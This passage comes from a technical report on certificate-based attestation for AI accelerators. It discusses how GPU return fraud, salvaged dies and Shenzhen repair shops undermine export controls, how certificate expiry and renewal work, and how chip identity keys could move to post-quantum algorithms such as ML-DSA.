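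Revocation would not stop a buyer from using a scrapped GPU if the buyer never attests it. A fuse-based scrap state would, provided the owner could still trigger it in a faulty chip. If the owner can't, they have to watch the recycler destroy the dies.

### Replacements for parts that never come back

If a supplier ships a replacement before it receives the faulty part, a customer can report a working GPU as broken and keep both. The customer's server will contain the expected eight registered GPUs. The ninth is no longer in the records and could go anywhere, including to a country prohibited under its export terms.

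To catch this, the supplier needs to record the GPU's certificate serial number in the return claim and put the certificate on hold when it ships the replacement. If the old module has not arrived after, say, 30 days, NVIDIA can make the revocation permanent. An honest customer loses little from the hold, because the replacement can do the attested work.

A more careful fraudster would return a dead GPU from somewhere else with a copied serial-number sticker. The supplier would challenge it and get no answer, as it would expect from a broken part. Certificates don't help much here, because they can identify only a chip that can still sign. The supplier would need another way to identify the die, such as a number in its fuses that test equipment can read even when the rest of the chip has failed.

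### Salvaged dies on new boards

The H100's memory shares a package with the GPU die, so a salvager would move the whole package from a broken module to another board. NVIDIA's certificate would correctly identify the die as genuine, but would not show who assembled the board or whether its power supply and other components are sound.

A register that paired each GPU certificate with its module's serial number would reveal the transplant. An authorised repairer who moved a package would create the same mismatch, so the register would also have to record legitimate repairs. Revocation helps only if someone had declared the package's original module scrapped and NVIDIA had revoked the GPU's certificate at that time. Revoking the certificate of every GPU on a mismatched board would punish owners for having their hardware repaired.

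### The Chinese repair trade

China has a large business in repairing GPUs that the United States does not allow NVIDIA to sell there. According to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report from that July, around a dozen small companies offered such repairs. Two of these companies, both in Shenzhen, gave that estimate. They mainly repair H100s but also work on A100s and other chips. Their owners spoke anonymously and supplied the figures for their businesses themselves.

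| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 15 years of repairing gaming GPUs; AI chips since late 2024 | Moved from renting out GPUs to repairing them in 2025 |
| AI chips repaired per month | Up to 500 | Up to 200 |
| Price per repair | 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) | About 10 per cent of the GPU's original price |

The first company has a room for 256 servers where it tests repaired GPUs under data-centre conditions. Companies in the trade offer services such as software testing, fan repair, diagnosis and repair of circuit boards and memory, and replacement of broken parts.

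At full capacity, the two companies would repair 8,400 chips a year. Industry sources told Reuters that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. If so, that capacity would correspond to roughly 17,000 to 42,000 GPUs in use among these two companies' customers alone. Some of those GPUs may have been imported lawfully, as many A100s were in the more than two years they were on sale before the United States banned their export to China in September 2022. The H100 is better evidence of smuggling, because it launched after the ban.

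Repair is also cheaper for owners than replacement. A server with eight of the weaker H20s was likely to cost more than 1 million yuan, or at least 125,000 yuan per GPU. Repairing an H100 at the first company's prices costs at most 16 per cent of that. Companies that train large models would probably also prefer the H100.

NVIDIA cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China. Elsewhere, it usually replaces defective GPUs under a warranty that normally lasts three years. A company spokesperson told Reuters that only NVIDIA and its authorised partners can provide the support customers need, and called using restricted products without it "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". That claim is hard to accept for the H100 and A100, at least for faults outside the GPU die, given the volume of repairs done in China without NVIDIA's support.

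The Shenzhen repairers don't need NVIDIA's signature or any secret key to replace a fan or fix a circuit board, and the repaired GPU keeps its original identity and certificate. Holders of smuggled GPUs can therefore get them repaired without sending them to NVIDIA or its partners. If only NVIDIA and its partners could repair the GPUs, export enforcement would benefit. Most smuggled GPUs would fail within about five years, and their holders would have to give them up or send them to a company that could check their certificates against sales records.

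NVIDIA could try to enforce vendor-only repair by designing GPUs that will not run with components it has not approved. This would have to start with new products. Lawful owners would then depend on NVIDIA for every repair, even after their warranties expired, and second-hand GPUs would lose value.

Controlling scrap would burden honest owners less. Repairers need spare parts, and dead GPUs are an obvious source. Even if a module's die is beyond repair and the module is worthless to an American data centre, its other components may be valuable in Shenzhen. Revoking the certificate would not reduce that value, so an owner who wants to keep scrap out of the repair trade has to destroy the whole module.

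## How long certificates last and what happens when they expire

A chip's certificate can expire while the chip still works, or it can long outlast the chip, because each part of the system has its own lifetime. A GPU that goes to a recycler in 2030 may carry a certificate that won't expire for almost 8,000 years.

- The chip lasts until it fails or its owner retires it, typically after some years.
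- The device identity key lasts as long as the fuses that hold it. A stolen copy stays usable after the chip has died.
- The certificate lasts until the end date written in it, unless the issuer revokes it first.
- The CA has a certificate with its own end date, and a private key that its operator might lose or destroy sooner.
- The status service signs answers that may last a day, using a key whose certificate may last three years.

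A verifier that follows the X.509 rules checks the dates of every certificate below the root, so the whole chain expires as soon as any of those certificates does.

### The year 9999

Cooper and colleagues' X.509 rules reserve the last second of the year 9999 for certificates with no well-defined end date. When someone complained that makers of connected devices issue certificates that never expire, Farrell (2020), who helped write the rules, replied in *SSL Certificates are expiring* that the date was added for just this kind of reason. A Mozilla bug report by nelson, *Ensure that NSS validates certs with indefinite expiration dates*, gives the example of certificates stored in a device's read-only memory. The IEEE standard for device identities, quoted in Moskowitz (2017), *Doubt regarding O-SSL and setting the duration of certificates*, recommends the date for factory certificates, and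 verifiers are expected to accept it indefinitely.

The manufacturer can often write a device's certificate only once. On the BlueField-3 network processor, for example, NVIDIA stores the certificate in write-protected memory. If that certificate expired in 2035, a working processor would start failing attestation that year, and its owner could not overwrite the stored copy.

The drawback is that the issuer can never delete a revocation. Suppose a CA revokes 10,000 certificates a year. If they last seven years and the CA revokes them halfway through on average, it can delete each entry after three and a half years, and its list levels off at about 35,000 entries. With the 9999 date, the list reaches 200,000 entries after twenty years and keeps growing. An online status service has the same problem, because a responder that deleted an old revocation could return "good" for a certificate whose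 key was stolen.

The CA's private key also has to stay available, because the CA normally certifies the keys that sign its status responses. NVIDIA could stop doing this for an obsolete product by revoking the CA for that model, but that would hurt anyone still using one of those GPUs.

### Published validity periods

The NVIDIA dates below come from sample output in NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation* and the sample status response in its API documentation. AMD and Intel publish validity periods in their certificate specifications.

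| Maker | Certificate | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | GPU and NVSwitch identity chains | Until 31 December 9999 |
| NVIDIA | Individual intermediates and root | No separate dates given |
| NVIDIA | Reference values for a GPU driver | Until 26 February 2027 |
| NVIDIA | Reference values for GPU start-up firmware | Until 23 April 2027 |
| NVIDIA | Reference values for NVSwitch firmware | Until 20 May 2026 |
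| NVIDIA | OCSP responder for H100 reference values | 31 October 2023 to 31 October 2026 |
| AMD | VCEK (processor) | 7 years |
| AMD | ASK (intermediate) | 25 years |
| AMD | ARK (root) | 25 years |
| Intel | PCK (processor or server) | About 7 years |
| Intel | Processor CA and Platform CA (intermediates) | About 15 years |
| Intel | Root | Until 31 December 2049 |
| Intel | Signer of reference data | About 7 years |

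NVIDIA's output gives one expiry date per chain and does not specify which certificate it belongs to, so an intermediate certificate might expire earlier. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists the CAs for Vera Rubin switch trays by name and fingerprint but gives no dates.

The validity period of an AMD or Intel certificate does not always fit within its issuer's. For example, if an Intel intermediate lasts 15 years, any seven-year certificate it issues after its first eight years will expire later than the intermediate. A certificate issued ten years in would expire two years after it.

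Services and software have the shortest-lived certificates. NVIDIA's sample responder certificate expired on 31 October 2026, and verifiers should reject any later answer that depends on it. Replacing it is easy because the responder sends its certificate with each answer, so verifiers only need to trust the CA above it. The sample does not show what NVIDIA replaced it with.

An issuer still has to remember to replace a certificate before it expires. Intel's certificate for signing reference data was valid from 21 May 2018 to 21 May 2025. As the expiry date approached, a customer named Kimura asked on Intel's support forum whether a new one would arrive in time (*Intel SGX TCB Signing Certificate Expiry on May 21, 2025*). An Intel moderator replied that the company had issued it that day. Kimura's company enforces the dates on everything it downloads from Intel, so a late replacement could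 have made it reject machines that had nothing wrong with them. Kimura also asked which date counts if the certificate expires before the data it signs, but the thread ends without an answer. A cautious verifier would use the earlier date.

### When an intermediate expires under a working chip

If an intermediate certificate expires, a strict verifier rejects every chip below it, including chips whose own certificates are valid until the year 9999. NVIDIA generally advises replacing a device whose certificate has expired, but that would waste a working GPU if only the intermediate had expired.

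The issuer can instead renew the intermediate with the same key. The CA above signs a new certificate with the same name and public key but a later end date. The signatures on the chips' certificates still verify because the intermediate's key has not changed. Even if the intermediate had certified 100,000 GPUs, the issuer would need to sign only one new certificate. Gu and colleagues found that an H100 gets its intermediates from the driver, so a driver update could deliver the renewed one. BlueField-3 carries its CA certificates in its software image, which NVIDIA can also update.

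Giving the intermediate a new key is far more work than renewing its certificate with the same key, because the issuer has to re-sign all 100,000 device certificates and get them to the verifiers. This is unavoidable if someone has copied the intermediate's key or if its algorithm has become too weak. Renewing with the same key also keeps any undetected copy of that key useful for longer.

AMD can easily renew a processor's certificate because it generates a new one at each request. A customer whose certificate is nearly seven years old can make another request with the same patch levels and will get a certificate for the same key with a new end date.

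Roots are harder to replace because verifiers have to hold them in advance. AMD also binds each product's root public key to the processors. It could extend the root certificate's validity period, but probably could not move existing processors to a new root key.

Some software avoids these problems by ignoring expiry dates, but this also lets thieves use expired certificates. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* describes two NVIDIA certificates that hackers stole in a 2022 breach. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but criminals used them to sign malware, and Windows would still load drivers signed with them.

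### Replacing the Secure Boot certificates

In 2026 Microsoft had to replace trusted certificates in virtually every Windows device, according to iTnews' *Windows Secure Boot certificates expire in June, Microsoft warns*. Secure Boot, a PC firmware feature, checks the signature on start-up software before running it. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* describes the keys and lists the firmware holds.

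- The Platform Key, which usually belongs to the PC's manufacturer, is at the top.
- Key Enrollment Keys come next. Microsoft has one, and manufacturers may have others. Their holders can change the two lists below.
- The allowed list determines whose start-up software may run.
- The forbidden list contains revocations.

Microsoft's original certificates dated from 2011. According to Notebookcheck, a technology site, the certificate for Microsoft's Key Enrollment Key expired on 24 June 2026, the one for other companies' start-up software on 27 June, and the one for the Windows boot loader on 19 October.

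Microsoft had created replacement Secure Boot certificates in 2023 and delivered them through Windows Update, so most home users did not have to do anything. The rollout was slow because some PCs' firmware might not handle the change. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 is now automatically rolling out the Secure Boot 2023 certificate* (2026) reports that only the June 2026 update extended it to most supported consumer PCs, after about two years of caution. The first of the old certificates expired that month.

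Manufacturers had to supply firmware updates for some models, and company administrators had to plan the change for the machines they managed. Microsoft published separate guidance for Linux and for confidential virtual machines, and held sessions about servers. On 29 June, when two of the certificates had already expired, it published advice for people whose devices were blocked from updating. Unsupported systems, including Windows 10 without extended security updates, did not get the new certificates, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft explains the security risks of Secure Boot certificates expiring in 2026*.

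PCs without the new certificates still start and install ordinary updates, but they get no new start-up protections or revocation lists, according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026). Such a PC can therefore keep trusting a faulty boot loader that Microsoft has revoked.

Updating in the wrong order was a more immediate danger. Windows Report's *Microsoft Clarifies June 2026 Secure Boot Deadline as Certificate Expiration Nears* warns that a PC may fail to start if its boot manager has a 2023 signature but its firmware trusts only the 2011 certificates. This can happen when someone turns Secure Boot off and later back on, because the firmware's certificates cannot change while Secure Boot is off.

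By 24 October all the 2011 certificates had expired. *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that PCs without the replacements still started but no longer received boot patches. Microsoft does not appear to have published how many PCs missed the change.

Windows PCs use another set of certificates to confirm that they are connected to Microsoft's update servers. These certificates expire on 17 May and 19 June 2027, according to Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* that PCs that miss this replacement could lose security fixes altogether.

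An accelerator maker replacing its root would have some advantages over Microsoft. The trusted copy is in the verifier's software rather than in the firmware of about a billion PCs, and an update could let that software accept both the old and new roots for several years. Verifiers that nobody maintains still wouldn't get the new root. Unlike the old PCs, those that enforce expiry dates would reject working chips once the old root expired.

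### Android's move to short-lived certificates

Android phones used to leave the factory with a private attestation key installed, and some of these keys leaked. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that people can import a leaked key into other devices, whose attestations then look valid until Google revokes the key. Google forbids manufacturers from using unprotected copies of these keys on phones they sell, but it cannot fully automate compliance checks and relies partly on manufacturers' assurances and audits.

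Revoking a leaked key can also cut the phone's owner off from services that require attestation. According to XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13*, owners could not fix this themselves and had to go to the manufacturer.

Google's answer was to stop installing attestation keys in factories. Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, describes the replacement, Remote Key Provisioning.

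1. Each phone generates a permanent key pair. The manufacturer reads out the public key and uploads it to Google, while the private key stays in the phone's secure hardware.
2. When the owner first connects the phone to the internet, it generates separate attestation keys. It asks Google to certify them and signs the request with its permanent private key.
3. Google checks the signature against the uploaded public key and returns certificates, which generally last up to two months.
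4. The phone gives each app a different attestation key. It repeats the request when the certificates expire or it runs out of keys.

Google can refuse to certify keys for phones running software it knows is compromised. A phone that installs the fix can then get new certificates without going to a repair shop. Google also splits the work between servers so that the server that recognises the phone does not see its attestation keys. Someone who extracted a phone's permanent private key could still request certificates in the phone's name until Google stopped accepting that key.

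The change took longer than planned. Remote provisioning arrived as an option in Android 12, and Bires expected it to become mandatory in Android 13. According to A-SIT Plus, the requirement came with Android 15. Quarkslab, a security company, lists Android 16 as the first version to rely on remote provisioning alone, as factory keys are phased out.

### Refusing renewal instead of revoking

If accelerators had two-month certificates, an issuer could exclude a chip by declining to renew its certificate. This would work even with verifiers that never contact a status server, provided they checked the expiry date. The issuer would still need a permanent record of the factory keys it no longer trusts, but only its renewal service would have to consult it.

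Excluding a chip by refusing to renew its certificate would be slow, however. If chips renewed their 60-day certificates on the last day, a refused chip would keep a valid one for another 30 days on average. With status answers that are valid for 24 hours, the average delay is 12 hours. Daily certificates would be about as fast, but the issuer would have to sign about 12 every second for a million accelerators.

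Chips would also need to renew their certificates early in case the issuer was unavailable. If they renewed 60-day certificates after 30 days, their certificates would stay valid through any outage of up to 30 days, but a thief with a copied key could keep using it for an average of 45 days after the issuer began refusing renewals.

Expiry mainly causes problems for chips that cannot reach the issuer. A spare GPU that spends six months in a warehouse would come out with an expired certificate, and so would every GPU in an isolated data centre unless someone regularly carried in new certificates. These chips would still compute, unlike chips with expired operating licences, but they would fail attestation. A customer could not tell from the certificate alone whether a chip had been offline or the issuer had refused to renew it. If the issuer went out of business, every chip would fail attestation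 within two months.

A long-lived factory certificate limits the damage, because the spare GPU can use it to prove its identity and enrol again. It is therefore probably best to keep that certificate for enrolment and use short-lived ones for everyday attestation. AMD and Intel already issue processor certificates through online services, so they could shorten the validity period without changing the silicon. An isolated site could run its own CA and renew certificates locally, needing the maker only when new chips arrived. That would suit an owner checking its own machines, but cloud customers who distrust the operator would still need certificates from the maker or another party they trust, because the operator would control the local CA.

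## Changing the algorithms of keys fixed in silicon

Renewing a certificate changes its end date but not the key's algorithm. The identity keys in the NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips described so far all use elliptic curves, and a large enough quantum computer could compute the private key from the public key. The maker would then have to give each chip an identity under a different algorithm, although much of the chip can no longer be changed.

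Cryptographic agility is the ability to switch algorithms with little disruption. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a White House budget office memorandum, tells federal agencies to make all their systems agile. Some parts of an accelerator allow more change than others.

| Part | Can it change after manufacture? | Effect on a new algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| CA and verifier software | Yes | Can add new algorithms and roots |
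| Updatable firmware | Yes | Can create and use new keys, if it has enough memory |
| First boot code, in read-only memory | No | Keeps checking firmware with its original algorithms |
| Fused secret | No | May be usable as the source of a new key |
| Cryptographic circuits | No | Firmware has to run a new algorithm in software, which is slower |

A fused secret is often just a random number that isn't specific to elliptic curves. The boot code derives an elliptic-curve key from it. DICE hides the device secret from updatable firmware, so a firmware update cannot derive a different kind of key from that secret.

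### Forging signatures in the future

Shor's algorithm, which dates from 1994, would break both elliptic-curve and RSA keys, but nobody has built a quantum computer that could run it on keys of practical size. Hive Systems' *AI Encryption Warning*, a security company's briefing, cites a survey in which experts put the chance of such a computer within ten years at 28 to 49 per cent. It also reports that the estimated number of qubits needed to break a 2048-bit RSA key fell from 20 million in 2019 to under one million in 2025. Breaking an elliptic-curve key would take fewer qubits.

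Encrypted data is already at risk, because an eavesdropper can record it now and decrypt it once a quantum computer can break the encryption. Signatures don't have this problem. If an H100 signs a report in 2026 and a verifier checks it the same day, a quantum computer built in 2036 can't affect what the verifier decided.

Signatures are at risk only once an attacker has a quantum computer that can break them. The attacker could then compute a chip's private key from the public key in its certificate and answer challenges as that chip without ever having touched it. A CA's key would be a better target, because the attacker could use it to certify any number of chips that don't exist.

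A GPU used for confidential computing faces both risks if it and its driver use elliptic curves to agree on their encryption keys. Replacing the key exchange is then more urgent than replacing the identity key, because someone may already be recording the traffic. It is also easier, because the driver and firmware can be updated.

Hardware makers have to plan for forgery early because their products last a long time. If a maker finishes a design in 2027, sells the chip from 2029 to 2031, and its customers use each one for five years, the last chips go out of use in 2036. Whatever the maker fixed in the boot code in 2027 has to stay secure for nine years. According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), NIST estimates that replacing the algorithms across all deployed technology could take 10 to 20 years.

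### Moving an old identity to a new key

Suppose an accelerator is sold in 2026 with a fused identity key on P-384, the elliptic curve that NVIDIA uses. In 2028 its maker releases firmware that supports ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature algorithm. The simplest migration would go like this.

1. The firmware generates an ML-DSA key pair. It encrypts the private key so that only this chip can recover it, and stores it in flash memory.
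2. The chip signs a certificate for the new public key with its P-384 key.
3. A verifier follows the chain from the ML-DSA key to the P-384 key and on to the maker's root.

Certifying a chip's new ML-DSA key with its old P-384 key adds no protection once attackers can break P-384. An attacker could compute the chip's P-384 private key, create an ML-DSA key pair on a laptop and sign a certificate for it, dated 2028. A verifier couldn't tell this certificate from the real one. The attacker still couldn't feasibly forge the real ML-DSA key's signatures, but wouldn't need to, because only a P-384 signature shows that a key belongs to the chip.

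A trusted party can remove this weakness by endorsing the new key while P-384 is still secure. It sends the chip a nonce, and the chip returns a request containing the nonce and the new public key, signed with both the old and new keys. The P-384 signature shows that the request comes from a genuine chip, and the ML-DSA signature shows that the sender holds the new private key. The trusted party checks the old certificate chain and its revocation status, then certifies the ML-DSA key under its own post-quantum CA.

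A verifier in 2036 can then ignore the P-384 chain and check only the new one. Someone who has broken P-384 by then can forge a request that looks genuine, but the trusted party will have stopped accepting such requests.

For this to work, the trusted party has to keep a record for each chip that includes:

- the old certificate and the new public key
- the signed request, with its nonce
- the firmware measurements and revocation status at the time
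- the date of the endorsement.

The trusted party should accept only one new key per chip, and it should protect the records with a post-quantum signature so that nobody can add entries later. The endorsement dates matter if P-384 turns out to have been broken earlier than anyone realised. For example, if someone had secretly been able to break it since January 2030, the trusted party could identify the endorsements made after that date and inspect those chips in person.

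The maker could act as the trusted party, or an operator could do it for its own verifiers as part of enrolling its chips.

Some chips will miss the endorsement deadline. If an operator has 100,000 accelerators and 3 per cent are in storage or awaiting repair at that point, 3,000 will have no trustworthy post-quantum identity. The operator would have to examine each one at a secure site before certifying it. The new key may also be easier to steal than the old one, because firmware has to handle it. On a chip where only a security processor can read the fused P-384 key, a firmware flaw might expose the ML-DSA key but not the fused one.

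### Four migration routes

The best time to add a post-quantum identity is during manufacturing, when the maker can certify it without relying on an older signature. Makers and owners have four main options.

| Route | Can it help chips already sold? | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second fused secret | Only with spare fuses and boot code that can use them | A leak of one secret does not expose the other | Extra fuses and factory work |
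| Two keys from one secret | Only if updatable code can use the secret | No extra fuses | A leak of the secret exposes both keys |
| Dual signatures | Yes, once the chip has an endorsed post-quantum key | A forger has to break both algorithms | More data and more complex checks |
| Replacing the hardware | Yes | Also removes the old boot code | Cost |

A second fused secret needs little space. An ML-DSA private key at the highest security level takes 4,896 bytes, but the chip can regenerate it from a 32-byte seed, so the maker needs to fuse only the seed.

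A chip can avoid even that by deriving both keys from one secret with a key derivation function (KDF):

elliptic-curve key = KDF(secret, "P-384")

ML-DSA seed = KDF(secret, "ML-DSA").

An attacker who uses a quantum computer to find the elliptic-curve key still can't find the ML-DSA seed, because they would have to reverse the KDF to recover the secret. Grover's algorithm, the best general quantum method, would reduce the search for a 256-bit secret from about 2^256 steps to 2^128, which is still infeasible. Caliptra 2.x derives its two identity keys in this way.

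AMD and Intel might be able to use this route on some existing processors. Both companies can calculate a processor's public key without getting it from the chip. If updatable code on the processor can derive an ML-DSA key from a secret that the company also holds, the company can calculate the same public key and certify it. This method uses no elliptic-curve signature, so it would work even after attackers had broken elliptic-curve cryptography. Using it would also make the company's store of secrets more valuable to a thief.

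With dual signatures, the chip signs each report twice, once with each algorithm. Vought specifies that the verifier must validate both signatures. If it accepts either one, an attacker need only forge the weaker one. The same danger arises when a chip and a verifier negotiate which algorithm to use, because an attacker can pretend to support only the old one. Vought therefore recommends ensuring that devices can be configured to use only acceptable algorithms. Dual signatures also protect against a flaw in the new algorithm, which has had less scrutiny than elliptic curves. Vought nonetheless calls hybrid designs "an intricate and resource-intensive stopgap" and asks agencies to weigh the costs before adopting them.

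Accelerators age quickly, so replacing them is less drastic than it sounds. An H100 bought in 2023 may well be retired before any of the deadlines below, and its owner can reasonably do nothing. Accelerators bought between now and about 2031 are harder to deal with, and their makers would do best to derive two keys from one secret and certify both in the factory. Owners who expect to keep chips without a post-quantum identity into the 2030s should get new keys endorsed early. Vought's memorandum requires federal agencies to prioritize replacing or decommissioning systems that can't support post-quantum or hybrid cryptography.

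### Why the new certificates are so large

ML-DSA is based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its public key consists of a matrix **A** and a vector

**t** = **As**₁ + **s**₂,

where **s**₁ and **s**₂ are secret vectors of small numbers. Without **s**₂, anyone could solve the equation for **s**₁. With it, nobody knows a practical way to recover the secrets, even on a quantum computer.

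Each entry in these vectors is a polynomial with 256 coefficients, which makes the keys and signatures large. At the highest security level, ML-DSA-87, **t** contains eight polynomials. The public key stores 10 bits of each coefficient, which takes 2,560 bytes, and a 32-byte seed from which anyone can regenerate **A**, for a total of 2,592 bytes. A signature takes 4,627 bytes, most of which store seven polynomials at 20 bits per coefficient.

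| | P-384 | ML-DSA-87 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Public key | 96 bytes | 2,592 bytes |
| Signature | 96 bytes | 4,627 bytes |
| Five of each, as in an H100's chain | 960 bytes | 36,095 bytes |

Names, dates and extensions add a few hundred bytes to each certificate under either algorithm. An ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes even at the lowest security level, more than the roughly 1 to 2 kilobytes given in Vought's memorandum, so a buffer sized from the memorandum would be too small.

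**Storage.** An H100 supplies only the bottom two certificates in its chain, and the driver supplies the rest. With ML-DSA-87, the keys and signatures in those two certificates would together grow from 384 bytes to about 14 kilobytes. That would easily fit in the GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory, but the security processor that handles the certificates may have little memory of its own. A network chip whose certificate is written into protected memory at the factory would need about 7 kilobytes there instead of a few hundred bytes.

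SPDM's original certificate messages use 16-bit length fields, which limit a chain to 65,535 bytes. Five ML-DSA-87 certificates fit, and the six-certificate chain on a BlueField-3 would also fit if it used ML-DSA-87, at about 43 kilobytes. Version 1.4 adds wider fields for longer chains. The size of a single message is more likely to cause trouble, because a verifier can fetch a certificate chain in pieces, but the answer to a challenge contains a whole signature. A device with a 4,096-byte buffer can't send a 4,627-byte signature in one message, so both sides need to support SPDM's method for splitting large messages into chunks.

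Transfer time depends on the connection. Over PCI Express, the main link between a server's CPU and its GPUs, sending 36 kilobytes takes negligible time. Management controllers often use a much slower bus. At 100 kilobits per second, with nine clock cycles per byte, the elliptic-curve data takes about 0.09 seconds and the ML-DSA data about 3.2 seconds. Reading the ML-DSA data from 72 GPUs one after another would take almost four minutes. A controller can avoid most of this transfer by storing the upper certificates, which many GPUs share.

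A chip that creates new keys and certificates at each boot has to run the new algorithm before it is ready. ML-DSA discards any signature that might reveal information about the private key and tries again, so signing time varies from one boot to the next. At the highest security level, it needs about four attempts on average. If a small controller took 100 milliseconds to generate a key and sign a certificate, two layers of firmware would add 0.2 seconds to boot time. A dedicated circuit would reduce the delay but can't be added to an existing chip.

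### Firmware signatures may change first

The maker signs each firmware release once, and every chip checks the signature before running the firmware. In attestation, the chip instead signs a report, and an outside verifier checks the signature.

A maker can move a chip's firmware signatures or its identity key to a post-quantum algorithm and leave the other unchanged. If only the firmware signatures are post-quantum, a quantum attacker can't get a real chip to run unapproved firmware but can impersonate the chip from another computer. If only the identity key is post-quantum, the attacker can't impersonate the chip but could load malicious firmware onto it. The measurements of that firmware would differ from the reference values, unless the attacker could also forge signed reference values to match. "Quantum-safe secure boot" in a product description therefore doesn't mean that the chip's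 identity is quantum-safe.

Entrust's *NSA Announces Update to Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0* (2024) explains that the US National Security Agency (NSA) gave firmware signing priority because the algorithm that validates the signature is hard to update. A finished chip's boot code accepts only the kinds of signatures it was built to check.

Makers can also sign firmware with LMS or XMSS, simpler algorithms that rely only on hash functions, whose security cryptographers understand well. Each private key contains a limited supply of one-time keys, and using any of them twice can let an attacker forge signatures. A maker that signs 50 releases a year in a secure facility can keep track of which ones it has used. Relying on a chip that answers thousands of challenges to do the same is riskier, because an attacker who resets the chip's counter could make it reuse a key. The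 NSA allows LMS and XMSS only for signing software and firmware, but allows ML-DSA-87 for signatures of any kind.

### The current deadlines

American rules set the most detailed timetable, but they apply to different buyers. The NSA's list of approved algorithms, the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), applies to national security systems, which include military, intelligence and classified systems. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new acquisitions for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Stern (2026) gives later milestones for equipment already in these systems.

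The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, applies to other important federal systems. It also calls for a proposed rule that would require covered federal contractors to comply with NIST's cryptographic standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030.

NIST's plan has the widest reach, because many companies and governments outside the federal system follow its standards. The final version, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), came out in October.

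| Date | Requirement | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New acquisitions use quantum-resistant algorithms | National security systems |
| 2030 | Only CNSA 2.0 algorithms for signing software and firmware | National security systems |
| 2030 | All equipment is capable of quantum resistance | National security systems |
| 31 December 2030 | Post-quantum key establishment | High-value and high-impact federal systems |
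| After 2030 | RSA and elliptic curves deprecated | Users of NIST standards |
| 2031 | All systems are quantum-resistant | National security systems |
| 31 December 2031 | Post-quantum signatures | High-value and high-impact federal systems |
| After 2035 | RSA and elliptic curves disallowed | Users of NIST standards |

"Deprecated" means that an organisation may keep using an algorithm at its own risk. NIST's 2024 draft plan would have deprecated only the weaker keys after 2030 and left stronger ones such as P-384 unrestricted until 2035, according to PQC Countdown's *NIST's Roadmap*. The final plan deprecates every approved key size after 2030, according to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), so a P-384 identity loses five years of full approval.

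The US Department of War is stricter about old equipment. Its systems must support post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030 or be phased out, and must use it by the end of 2031 unless otherwise noted.

The executive order puts key establishment a year ahead of signatures, which makes sense for data that someone may already be recording. Hardware designers have reason to put signatures first. DMTF called signatures the "immediate need" in a 2024 plan for SPDM.

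None of these rules applies directly to a private cloud company with commercial customers. But makers sell much the same accelerators to governments and companies, and designing a separate identity system for each would be expensive, so the January 2027 rule is likely to influence chips for everyone. A GPU whose only identity key uses P-384 appears not to meet that rule.

### Support in standards and products

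The standards are ahead of the products. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) reached version 1.4 in May 2025. This was the first version to support post-quantum algorithms for both authentication and key exchange, according to *Post-quantum security in platform management*, a post by PQShield, which sells such cryptography. Version 1.4 covers ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for key exchange, at all their security levels. StorageNewsletter's *Industry Standards Groups Advance Security with SPDM Standard* reports that DMTF and the groups behind PCI Express, the TPM and other hardware standards announced that they were aligning SPDM with CNSA 2.0.

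To have a post-quantum identity, a chip that supports SPDM 1.4 also needs an ML-DSA key, a certificate for that key and a chain of ML-DSA signatures up to a root that verifiers trust. If one CA in the chain signs with an elliptic-curve key, an attacker with a quantum computer can forge everything below it.

Certificate standards are less settled. A draft IETF profile specifies ML-DSA-87 signatures for certificates that comply with CNSA 2.0. In July 2025 a proposal to IEEE 802 recommended adding ML-DSA at all three security levels to 802.1AR, the standard that defines the IDevID and LDevID. It also suggested adding a note that government agencies intend to require ML-DSA-87 despite its large keys.

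DICE needs little change at its core, because quantum computers weaken its hash functions much less than they weaken elliptic-curve cryptography. Makers have to add post-quantum algorithms to the key and certificate profiles that build on DICE. Google's engineers wrote one such profile, the Open Profile for DICE, around elliptic-curve signatures.

Caliptra moved to post-quantum algorithms in two stages. Version 1 could check an LMS signature on firmware as well as an elliptic-curve one, but its identity keys were all on P-384. Version 2.0 added a circuit for ML-DSA-87 and a second identity chain that uses it, and version 2.1 added ML-KEM. A chip maker that adopts version 2.x can therefore replace the algorithms for firmware and identity signatures at the same time.

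It is harder to establish which algorithms the latest accelerators and processors support. AMD and NVIDIA helped found the Caliptra project, but that doesn't show which of their products contain Caliptra or which version they use. In their published certificate formats, the H100 and AMD's VCEK use P-384, and Intel's PCK uses P-256, a smaller curve. AMD's root and intermediate CAs use RSA. Without a published certificate chain for Rubin GPUs, outsiders can't tell which algorithms they use.

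Buyers will have to put post-quantum questions to vendors, and NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* lists a document from 4 November 2026 that contains such questions. For an accelerator, a buyer should ask separately about the firmware signatures, the device identity key, every CA above that key and the signatures on reference values.

### AI-assisted attacks and the NSA's warning

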